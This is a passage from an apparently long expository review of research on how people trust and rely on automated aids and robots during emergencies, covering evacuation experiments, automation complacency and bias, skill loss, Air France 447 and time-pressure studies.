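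The researchers fitted a model that scores each exit based on how far away it is, how many people have already chosen it, whether staff are directing people to it and whether it is familiar. The probability that someone will choose an exit is *e* raised to the power of that exit's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the exits on the floor. If one exit scores 1 and the only other exit scores 0, the model predicts that 73 percent of people will take the higher-scoring one.

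Familiarity raised an exit's score more in false alarms than in drills. People were also more inclined to follow the crowd in false alarms.

The result for familiarity warrants caution. It appears only in a model that lets the effect of familiarity vary with the type of event, the crowd and the floor. In a simpler model, people seemed to prefer unfamiliar exits. The estimated difference between drills and false alarms is also implausibly large, at 34 points on a scale where a single point can raise the chance of someone choosing an exit from 50 to 73 percent. Such estimates often occur when nearly everyone in some part of the data made the same choice, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. Tong and colleagues also assumed that people knew the exits in everyday use, without asking them. The drills took place in the morning, while the false alarms came later in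 the day.

If the difference is real, people are less attached to the familiar in drills than when they think they might be in danger. An emergency service that tests a new AI tool in an exercise could then overestimate how much staff would use it in a flood. The library study did not involve tools, so this is only a reason for caution when designing drills.

### The robot that everyone followed

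People do not always choose the familiar way out in an emergency. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed an unfamiliar robot during a simulated fire, away from the door they had come in by. Half of them had seen the robot guide badly a few minutes earlier.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the participants were mostly college students who did not know the study's real purpose. Each followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For half of the participants it went straight to the room, and for the others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participants read an article with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial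 smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building rather than to the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The researchers then tested another 16 people with robots that performed worse. In some cases, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people in the dark-room version still did not leave the way they had come in, though only six people took part in it, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. His *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018) reports that, overall, 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed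 in some way followed it or stood by it.

Every participant met the robot, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many would have gone back to the entrance without it. But based on Summerland and IKEA, we would expect at least some of the 26 to choose the way they knew.

### Why the virtual experiments came out differently

The result surprised the researchers because people in their virtual experiments had been much less willing to use a robot again after it guided them badly. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two on-screen mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In one version, the researchers described the task as an emergency in which people would survive only if they got out in time. After bad guidance in the first maze, 31 of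 60 people used the robot again, compared with 29 of 30 after good guidance.

When the stake was a small cash bonus instead, 42 of 60 people kept using the bad robot. Some were curious, and others thought it was better than no help. People in the emergency version were also warier from the start. About 70 percent chose the robot for the first maze, compared with 85 percent of those playing for money.

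The mazes had no familiar exit to go back to. A later simulation, reported in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), was closer to the experiment with smoke. A robot led people through a virtual office building to a meeting room, sometimes by a roundabout route, and offered to guide them out when an emergency began. Again, many fewer people followed the robot if it had taken a roundabout route. An apology or a promise from the robot could persuade some of them to follow it, but only if it came when they were choosing an exit and not straight after the mistake.

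The results probably differ partly because people in the simulations were asked whether they wanted the robot's help, while those in the smoky corridor were not. Many participants in the corridor focused on the robot and did not notice the exit sign, so Wagner accepts that they may not have realised they had a choice. If so, following the robot was little evidence of trust. Most participants said afterwards that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner thinks they may have inferred this from what they had just done.

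### Politeness, authority and low perceived danger

People may also have followed the robot because they did not feel they were in danger. Several said they had seen and smelt the smoke but did not think they were at immediate risk, and some attributed the smoke to the experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, a 2022 paper, describes a more frightening version in which bystanders collapse in the smoke, but the experiment was still under way at the time of writing.

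Participants may also have followed the robot out of politeness. They had agreed to help with a study in which researchers asked them to follow it, and they may have thought they should keep doing so. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggested that the robot stood in for the person who had given the instructions. The researchers thought it might have become an authority figure. Politeness is a less convincing reason to head for a dark, blocked room, though someone who felt safe would have had little to lose by going along with the robot.

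If the participants felt safe, we can learn little about fear from the experiment. The same is true of the IKEA experiment, where most customers chose the familiar exit when the distances were similar and the emergency door was shut. Neither group seems to have been very frightened, so a difference in stress is unlikely to explain why only the IKEA customers favoured the familiar exit. It probably mattered more that the robot was conspicuous and gave a clear direction, unlike a shut emergency door.

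The robot's label probably helped too. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that some participants said they had followed it because of its lit-up sign. Booth and colleagues tested how much appearance matters by having a robot ask passers-by to let it into student dormitories at Harvard. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone helped a plain robot. When it carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 did.

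### Later work on robot guides

More recent experiments have also found that most people follow a robot, though many of these studies come from Wagner's own group, now at Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent of the 112 people tested, under various conditions, followed it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar set-up in which 12 of 14 people followed the robot.

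By contrast, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another group's simulated evacuation in which only about 12 percent of people followed a robot. This may be partly because evacuees can follow one another instead. In a virtual experiment, Wagner's group tested robots with and without a crowd running the other way. More people followed a robot that led them all the way to the exit than followed a series of robots that each pointed to the next. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations also made people more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going elsewhere.

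Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, would prefer robots to keep out of the way in evacuations. They argue that legal liability and the risk of people trusting robots too much largely rule out giving robots authority. The 56 people in their virtual hotel evacuation most liked robots that pulled over to the side of the corridor and least liked those that took the shortest path to the exit.

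### Three kinds of familiarity

Familiarity can mean knowing a place, having practised a skill, or knowing a source of advice. Separating these meanings makes the findings on exits and robots easier to reconcile.

People can become familiar with a place very quickly. A guest at Summerland might have walked through the entrance only once, earlier that day, so leaving by it need not reflect a well-drilled routine. Using a known exit can also be sensible, because it leads outside, whereas an unknown door might be locked. The open emergency door at IKEA may have worked so well because customers could see where it led. People can also be familiar with a type of building. When the MGM Grand Hotel in Las Vegas burned in 1980, most guests on the floors above the fire left by the stairs at the ends of the building, perhaps because hotels usually have stairs at the end of the corridor.

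A practised skill is one that a person can perform quickly and with little thought after much repetition. The experiments on relapse errors are closer to this kind of familiarity than exit choice is, because walking to a different exit requires no new skill. Exit choice is therefore weak evidence of whether a commander could operate a new mapping program under pressure.

People know a source of advice when they have enough experience with it to judge how often it is right. The people in the smoky corridor had only a few minutes' experience with the robot, and half had seen it make mistakes, yet they followed it. Apparently, people will follow a source that lacks a good record if it is conspicuous, looks official and tells them what to do when they have no plan of their own.

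An AI aid can be unfamiliar in one of these ways but not in another. A dispatcher in Copenhagen needs no new skill to act on a cardiac arrest alert, but may at first have little idea how often the alerts are right. A flood officer may have used a mapping program for years but be working in a town they have never visited. The prediction that staff will set aside a new AI aid is mainly about skill, so it is more plausible for an officer newly trained on the mapping program than for a dispatcher receiving alerts. The robot experiments suggest that dispatchers could also have the opposite problem and rely on the alerts before they have good reason to.

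## Automation complacency and the loss of a manual fallback

People may rely on a new aid before they know how good it is, and they can stop checking one that has worked well for months. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Infrequent checking alone does not establish complacency, because a dispatcher who seldom checks software that rarely fails may be making good use of limited time.

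Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which means following an aid's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing an event because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). Suppose a dispatcher in Copenhagen stops listening for signs of cardiac arrest because software is also monitoring the call. The dispatcher is complacent, even on calls where nothing goes wrong. The dispatcher makes an omission error if they miss a cardiac arrest because no alert appears. They make a commission error if they treat a false alert as a real cardiac arrest when the caller has just said that the patient is sitting up and talking.

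Trust is an attitude, and high trust does not always lead to complacency. An engineer may trust a pump controller completely and still read its gauges every hour because the rules require it. A colleague who distrusts the controller may skip the readings because two other alarms are sounding. Complacent people are not necessarily lazy. In the experiment that first measured complacency, the people who missed most of the failures were busy with other work.

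### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. Participants did two by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks. The third task was to watch engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated system detected and corrected most malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

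For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every ten-minute period. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation noticed about 33 percent of the malfunctions that the system missed, compared with 82 percent for those with variable automation. When they had done all three tasks by hand beforehand, participants had caught more than 70 percent of malfunctions, so those with constant automation were worse at spotting a faulty gauge than they had been without automation.

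Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people whose only task was to watch the gauges. These participants caught nearly all of the failures, however reliable the automation was. It is therefore unlikely that people in the first experiment missed failures because they couldn't read the gauges or were bored, since watching gauges is duller with nothing else to do. However, the automation missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, so the result does not show that someone with a single task would notice a failure that happens once a year.

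In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explained such findings in terms of attention. People with several tasks shift attention from the automated task to the manual ones. This usually works, because a neglected joystick task goes wrong within seconds while the automated task carries on. Each period without a failure then makes less checking seem sufficient. In their view, attention plays a similar part in automation bias, and both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners.

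If this is right, a dispatcher would check the software least on the busiest nights, even without feeling afraid. The 1993 experiment varied the number of tasks people had, not their stress, so it supports a prediction about workload rather than fear.

### When does a missed failure show complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure shows complacency only if the person was checking less often than an observer who divided attention in the best possible way. Even that observer would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurred, because every look at a gauge takes time from something else. Experiments that record only how many failures people catch therefore cannot show whether those people were complacent.

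Suppose an automated pump fails on average once every 1,000 minutes, and the failure does 20 points of damage for every minute that it goes unnoticed. Each check loses the operator 1 point of work. If the operator checks every *T* minutes, a failure will go unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average. Over 1,000 minutes, the operator will lose an average of 1,000/*T* points to the checks and 10*T* points (20 × *T*/2) to the failure.

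| Time between checks | Cost of checking | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 33 | 300 | 333 |

The best interval between checks is ten minutes. Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as missed unless the operator reports it within four minutes. An operator who checks every ten minutes will miss 60 percent of failures despite checking exactly as often as they should. One who checks every half hour is complacent and will miss about 87 percent.

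The best interval between checks also depends on how much harm a failure does. If an unnoticed failure did 2,000 points of damage a minute instead of 20, the operator should check every minute, and someone who checked every ten minutes would be complacent.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson modeled how often people should check the one automated task among several in a flight simulation. According to the model, how often they should check doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should presumably get worse as people get used to a reliable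 machine. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

The objection matters because it affects the remedy. Missing two-thirds of failures is a problem in a control room whether or not we call it complacency. But if operators are already checking as often as they should, telling them to be more vigilant will only take their attention away from other work. They would need a better alarm or fewer tasks instead.

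### Checking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings people checked as well as whether they caught an aid's mistake. In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to diagnose it, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for a minute while the repair took place. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

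One group worked without help. The others had one of three aids, which differed in how much they did:

- One gave a diagnosis.
- Another also listed the actions to take.
- The most automated aid gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, then carried out the actions once the student approved.

All the students worked by hand for 40 minutes, then most of them had an aid for two hours, and finally everyone worked by hand again.

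Students using one of the aids diagnosed nearly all of the ordinary faults correctly, while those working without help diagnosed 91 percent correctly. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 for those with the other aids. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so students with the most automated one were apparently quicker to accept them. For the most complicated faults, these students also skipped more of the steps needed to confirm the diagnosis.

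Near the end of the two hours, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. The researchers had warned the students that this could happen and told them to check, but 18 of the 42 followed the wrong advice. The share ranged from 36 to 50 percent across the three aids, with no clear difference between them. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Only 7 of the 18 had skipped any of the checks they needed to make. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the diagnosis but followed the diagnosis anyway. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it looked at the numbers without taking them in. If so, counting how often people check an aid, as in the pump example, will underestimate how much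 they overlook.

Even so, the students were probably better off with an aid. During those two hours, each faced 19 faults, of which the aid diagnosed 18 correctly and one wrongly. By a rough calculation from the group averages, students with an aid got about 18.6 right, and those without one got 17.3. But the aid would do more harm than good if it tended to fail in the rare cases where a mistake could kill someone.

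In the second experiment, 88 students used only the most automated aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Those who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly throughout the session, even after their trust in the aid had begun to recover. The number of correct diagnoses before the final failure (5 or 20) made no clear difference.

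Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. In the second experiment, students still made errors after a warning, which supports the conclusion about instructions. But experiencing a real failure did help, which is a reason to show failures during training.

The second experiment also gave more direct evidence that people can check readings without taking them in. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked the student what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong advice, 6 had not checked everything and 4 had checked but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. The numbers are small, but students seem rarely to have trusted the aid over readings they knew contradicted it.

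### What is left when the automation stops

Noticing that an aid has failed is of little use to someone who can't do the work without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to produce this situation. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have lost some of the skill needed to take over.

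Bainbridge gives the example of changing the output of an industrial process. A skilled operator brings the process smoothly to the new level with a few small adjustments, while an unskilled one overshoots, corrects too far and has to correct again. It is then hard to tell whether a fault or the operator's clumsy control is making the process behave oddly. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

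Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Even an operator who has kept up both skill and knowledge may not know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine doesn't get that time. Decades before Manzey and colleagues' experiments, Bainbridge also observed that making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

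People who usually rely on automation, such as pilots who always fly on autopilot, lose their practised method if the automation stops. They may also be too out of practice to fall back on the old manual method. Planners who worry that staff will abandon a new aid in a crisis might therefore need to worry, some years later, that staff can't manage without it.

Operators sometimes resist the loss of a manual fallback. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. Switching may have kept the operators in practice, though to a manager it would look like disuse of the automation.

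Manzey and colleagues found only a slight loss of skill. When the students in the first experiment went back to working by hand, they diagnosed faults as accurately as before and more quickly. Students whose aid had only given advice had also become better at keeping the oxygen level within its limits. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs had not been doing this work by hand, and they did slightly worse at it than at the start. But the students in this experiment had used the aid for only two hours, and skills may decline much more over months or years.

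### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

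The crash does not fit the definition of complacency well, although people often cite it as an example. A warning sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and the copilot immediately said that he had the controls. Within about ten seconds, both copilots had also noticed a problem with the speed readings, but they did not fly the aircraft safely by hand.

Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which was based on controlling the aircraft's pitch and thrust. They had no in-flight training in using it, or in flying by hand, at high altitude. The French accident investigation agency's final report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the pilot's excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by this lack of training.

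The investigators also thought that strong emotion makes information harder to recall and sends people back to simple rules. This is close to the premise that people fall back on practised methods, but these copilots had little or no practice at hand-flying at that altitude. This may not be a loss of skill, since they may never have had it. Bainbridge had also foreseen this problem, warning that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

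Lack of practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the speed readings failed, the aircraft also lost its normal protection against stalling. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept, and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The guidance bars on the display disappeared and reappeared, and at times pointed nose-up. If the pilot was following them, automation bias may also have contributed. Other crews had also lost their speed readings in cruise and not applied the procedure, yet they had stayed close to their intended flight path.

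### Skill loss among professionals who use AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can highlight possible adenomas (growths that may become cancerous) on the live video. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had started using such a system performed without it.

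Four centres in Poland introduced AI at the end of 2021, and doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. According to a media release on Scimex, a science news service, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts.

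This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the study period ended only about three months after the AI was introduced. But three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) of *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI. The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to flag something, and so searched less carefully without it. That would be a change in attention rather than a loss of ability, and might be easier to reverse.

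The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could also account for some of the fall. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors were searching less well even when the AI was on. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but other things may also have changed.

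*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes a randomised experiment on whether AI affects how well people learn a skill. Fifty-two software developers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the others scored 67 percent. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

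The experiment involved a single session and a written quiz, so it is weak evidence about skills that people build over years of work. It does suggest that experienced staff and recruits may face different risks. A dispatcher who starts using an AI aid after twenty years of experience can let an old skill weaken. One who has used the aid since the first day of training may never learn to recognise a cardiac arrest without it, and would have no manual method if it failed.

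## How time pressure changes the use of automated aids

Years of working with an aid can leave a person unable to manage without it. Time pressure might make people dependent on an aid much sooner, because someone with five seconds to judge an X-ray has little chance to form their own opinion. Researchers have tested this by giving people an aid and varying how long they had to decide. The experiments test whether hurried people rely on the aid more, and most also show whether relying on it more helps them.

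### Searching for targets with an aid

Rice and Keller's 2009 experiment is the usual source for the claim that time pressure increases reliance on automated aids. Participants who had enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure reduced this disuse. Participants under time pressure complied more and did as well as the aid or better, according to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013).

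Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also varied how reliable the aid was. Their participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission, and those under time pressure again depended on the aid more. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be used to stop people from neglecting a good aid. This would be risky with emergency staff, who may not know in advance whether the aid is reliable.

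The benefit also depends on how difficult the task is. In the 2013 follow-up, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find than when they were difficult. Someone who can spot a target at a glance has little to gain from an automated aid, even in a hurry.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no increase in reliance under time pressure. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw each image in full for a fifth of a second, then had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much they searched. Some had 5 seconds for each bag and others had 10. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat.

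Participants were right in 90.4 percent of trials when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 percent when they had 5. The aid did not clearly change this difference. Participants were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3 percent) than with it (86.3 percent). Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments put people under much more time pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. Their task was also fairly easy and the aid only moderately reliable, so it made sense for participants not to rely on it too heavily.

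In two other luggage experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per image and tested aids of high and low reliability. When the advice came before people inspected the bag, time pressure made them less accurate whether or not they had an aid. When people inspected the bag before seeing the advice, time pressure reduced accuracy only for those without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

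In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2024) report that time pressure made people worse at searching for letters hidden in a simulated medical image when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they often followed its advice without checking thoroughly. Yet people using the aid still did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had.

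### When is it best to follow the aid?

If people with an aid get fewer answers right than the aid alone, they must be rejecting its correct advice more often than they catch its mistakes. Whether they would do better to follow it every time depends on how good they are at the task and how well they can judge which answer is right when they disagree with the aid.

Suppose a screener correctly judges whether a bag contains a threat 80 percent of the time when unhurried and 65 percent when hurried. An automated aid is right 85 percent of the time in both cases. For simplicity, assume also that the aid is no more likely to be wrong on bags the screener gets wrong, and that all mistakes are equally bad.

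A screener who always follows the aid will be right 85 percent of the time, which is 5 percentage points better than an unhurried screener working alone and 20 points better than a hurried one.

The screener could instead accept the aid's answer when it matches their own and look again when it doesn't. Without time pressure, the screener and the aid are both right on 68 percent of bags (0.80 × 0.85) and disagree on 29 percent. If a second look resolves 70 percent of the disagreements correctly, the screener will be right on about 88 percent of bags (68 + 0.70 × 29).

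When the screener is rushed, the screener and the automated aid are both right on only about 55 percent of bags, and they disagree on about 40 percent. A rushed second look at the bags they disagree on will probably be less accurate too. If it settles 60 percent of those disagreements correctly, the screener will be right on about 79 percent of all bags.

| | Never follow | Always follow | Look again after a disagreement |
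|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| Hurried | 65% | 85% | 79% |

A screener should check the aid when there is time and otherwise follow it. To do better than the aid, the screener must settle more than 59 percent of disagreements with it correctly when unhurried, and more than 75 percent when hurried. The threshold is higher under time pressure because a hurried screener is more often the one who is wrong when the two disagree.

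An experimenter would see this screener rely more on the aid under time pressure, but this would not be misuse. It would be misuse if the aid were right only 60 percent of the time, because even a hurried screener would do better alone. An aid that works well on routine days could become that inaccurate in a disaster. The screener also has less reason to follow the aid if both tend to fail on the same difficult bags, because they will then seldom disagree when the aid is wrong.

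The screener could also treat the aid's two answers differently. In the 2021 luggage experiment, 30 of the 60 bags in each block contained a threat. The aid missed one of these and raised eight false alarms, so it was right 22 times out of 23 when it reported no threat, but only 29 times out of 37 when it reported one. A hurried screener could accept the "no threat" answers and spend the time saved on checking the alerts. At a real airport, where threats are rare, nearly all the alerts would be false. Accepting every "no threat" answer might still be unwise, because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

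### Following AI advice against the clock

The screener's problem is simple because the aid's reliability is known. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people work with an AI without telling them how often it was right. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens using lists of symptoms and rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a clock that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though participants could keep working after it ran out.

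In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Some of them saw the AI's recommendation with each puzzle. When the recommendation was wrong or inferior, they gave the same answer as the AI 51 percent of the time without the clock and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked against the clock kept much of their speed after it was removed, so the blocks without it did not measure unhurried behaviour well.

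The second experiment avoided this problem by having each of 316 people work either with the clock or without it throughout. Under time pressure, agreement with the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations rose from 41 to 59 percent, and the time spent on each puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. The scores of people with the AI fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, while the scores of people without it fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Hurried people were therefore still much better off with the AI, even though they accepted more of its bad advice. They also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, unlike most of the people in Rieger and Manzey's experiments.

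Another group had to answer each puzzle before seeing the recommendation. Under time pressure, they agreed with bad recommendations 44 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who saw the recommendation first. The group that answered first took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also had people answer first, but chose a task at which people do little better than chance. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time. For some reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

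In Haduong and Smith's study, people under time pressure were more likely to abandon a correct answer because of wrong advice from an AI, and their accuracy fell slightly. The researchers think stress made them rely on the AI more. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people had simply followed the AI more, they should also have used its correct advice to fix more of their own mistakes. They did not, and those who were also given a written explanation fixed fewer. Time pressure may therefore have made people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than more reliant on the AI in general.

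These participants also hurried more than they needed to. They had 30 seconds for each timed review, about as long as they spent on untimed ones, but used only about 20. A visible countdown can evidently make people rush even when they have enough time.

Professionals rely on AI more under time pressure too, though the increase may be small. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, and two weeks later they did so again with an AI's estimates. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), so someone who moved from 20 to 40 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 60 percent would score 0.5. The average was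 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

For one kind of DNA test, it matters whether tumour cells make up at least 25 percent of the sample. In 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7 percent), participants' estimates were on the correct side of this threshold when they worked alone but on the wrong side, like the AI's, when they used the AI. These mistakes were few, but they were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true figure compared with 19 without it. Participants made the two estimates two weeks apart, so some of the changes may be due to ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence.

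With the countdown, the AI still reduced the professionals' average error, from 15.3 points when they worked alone to 12.2. However, when they switched to the AI's side of the 25 percent line, the point where a doctor has to make a decision, 38 of the changes were for the worse and 29 for the better.

Time pressure can limit how much people see as well as how long they have to think. Hua (2023) showed 56 people images of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds in an identity-matching task, then let them revise their decisions after seeing an automated system's decisions. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) reported that time pressure increased reliance on automation in face matching. Some increase would be sensible, because people who have only glimpsed a face know less about it than people who have studied it.

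A military-style experiment by Tatasciore and Loft adds less evidence than its setting might suggest. People had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that those with 12 seconds noticed fewer of the aid's mistakes.

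Salatino and colleagues asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with and without AI advice, in 4 or 15 seconds. They expected people to rely on the AI more when they had only 4 seconds. The only effect on decisions they report is from the scenario. Participants attacked 96 percent of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent when it clearly was not, and 60 percent when there was a moral dilemma. We can infer little about reliance from these attack rates, because people could follow the AI much more often without changing the total number of attacks. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice, and also when they had less time.

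### The missile-planning experiment

In most of these experiments, the advice appeared automatically. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested an aid that people had to call up. This experiment is perhaps the most useful for comparing the two predictions, because both appear in it.

Participants had to assign missiles on several ships to a set of missions, but there were not enough missiles for every mission. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also gave priority to the most important missions, missiles with a high chance of hitting their targets, and ships due back in port soon.

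Participants could make the matches by hand or ask the software for a complete plan, which they could then improve by hand. The software's plan always met the requirements for warheads and navigation equipment but was usually not the best one possible, as the researchers explained during training.

Everyone did a calm version and a hurried version of the task, in random order. In the calm version, they had five minutes. The hurried version began in the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities. Participants then had a minute and a half to revise the plan.

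The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at MIT. Time pressure doubled the odds that they would call the automation, with a plausible range of 1.16 to 3.42 times. If half of a group would call it without time pressure, doubling the odds means two-thirds would call it under pressure. People used the automation about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both versions of the task, so the increase was not due to one version being harder from the start.

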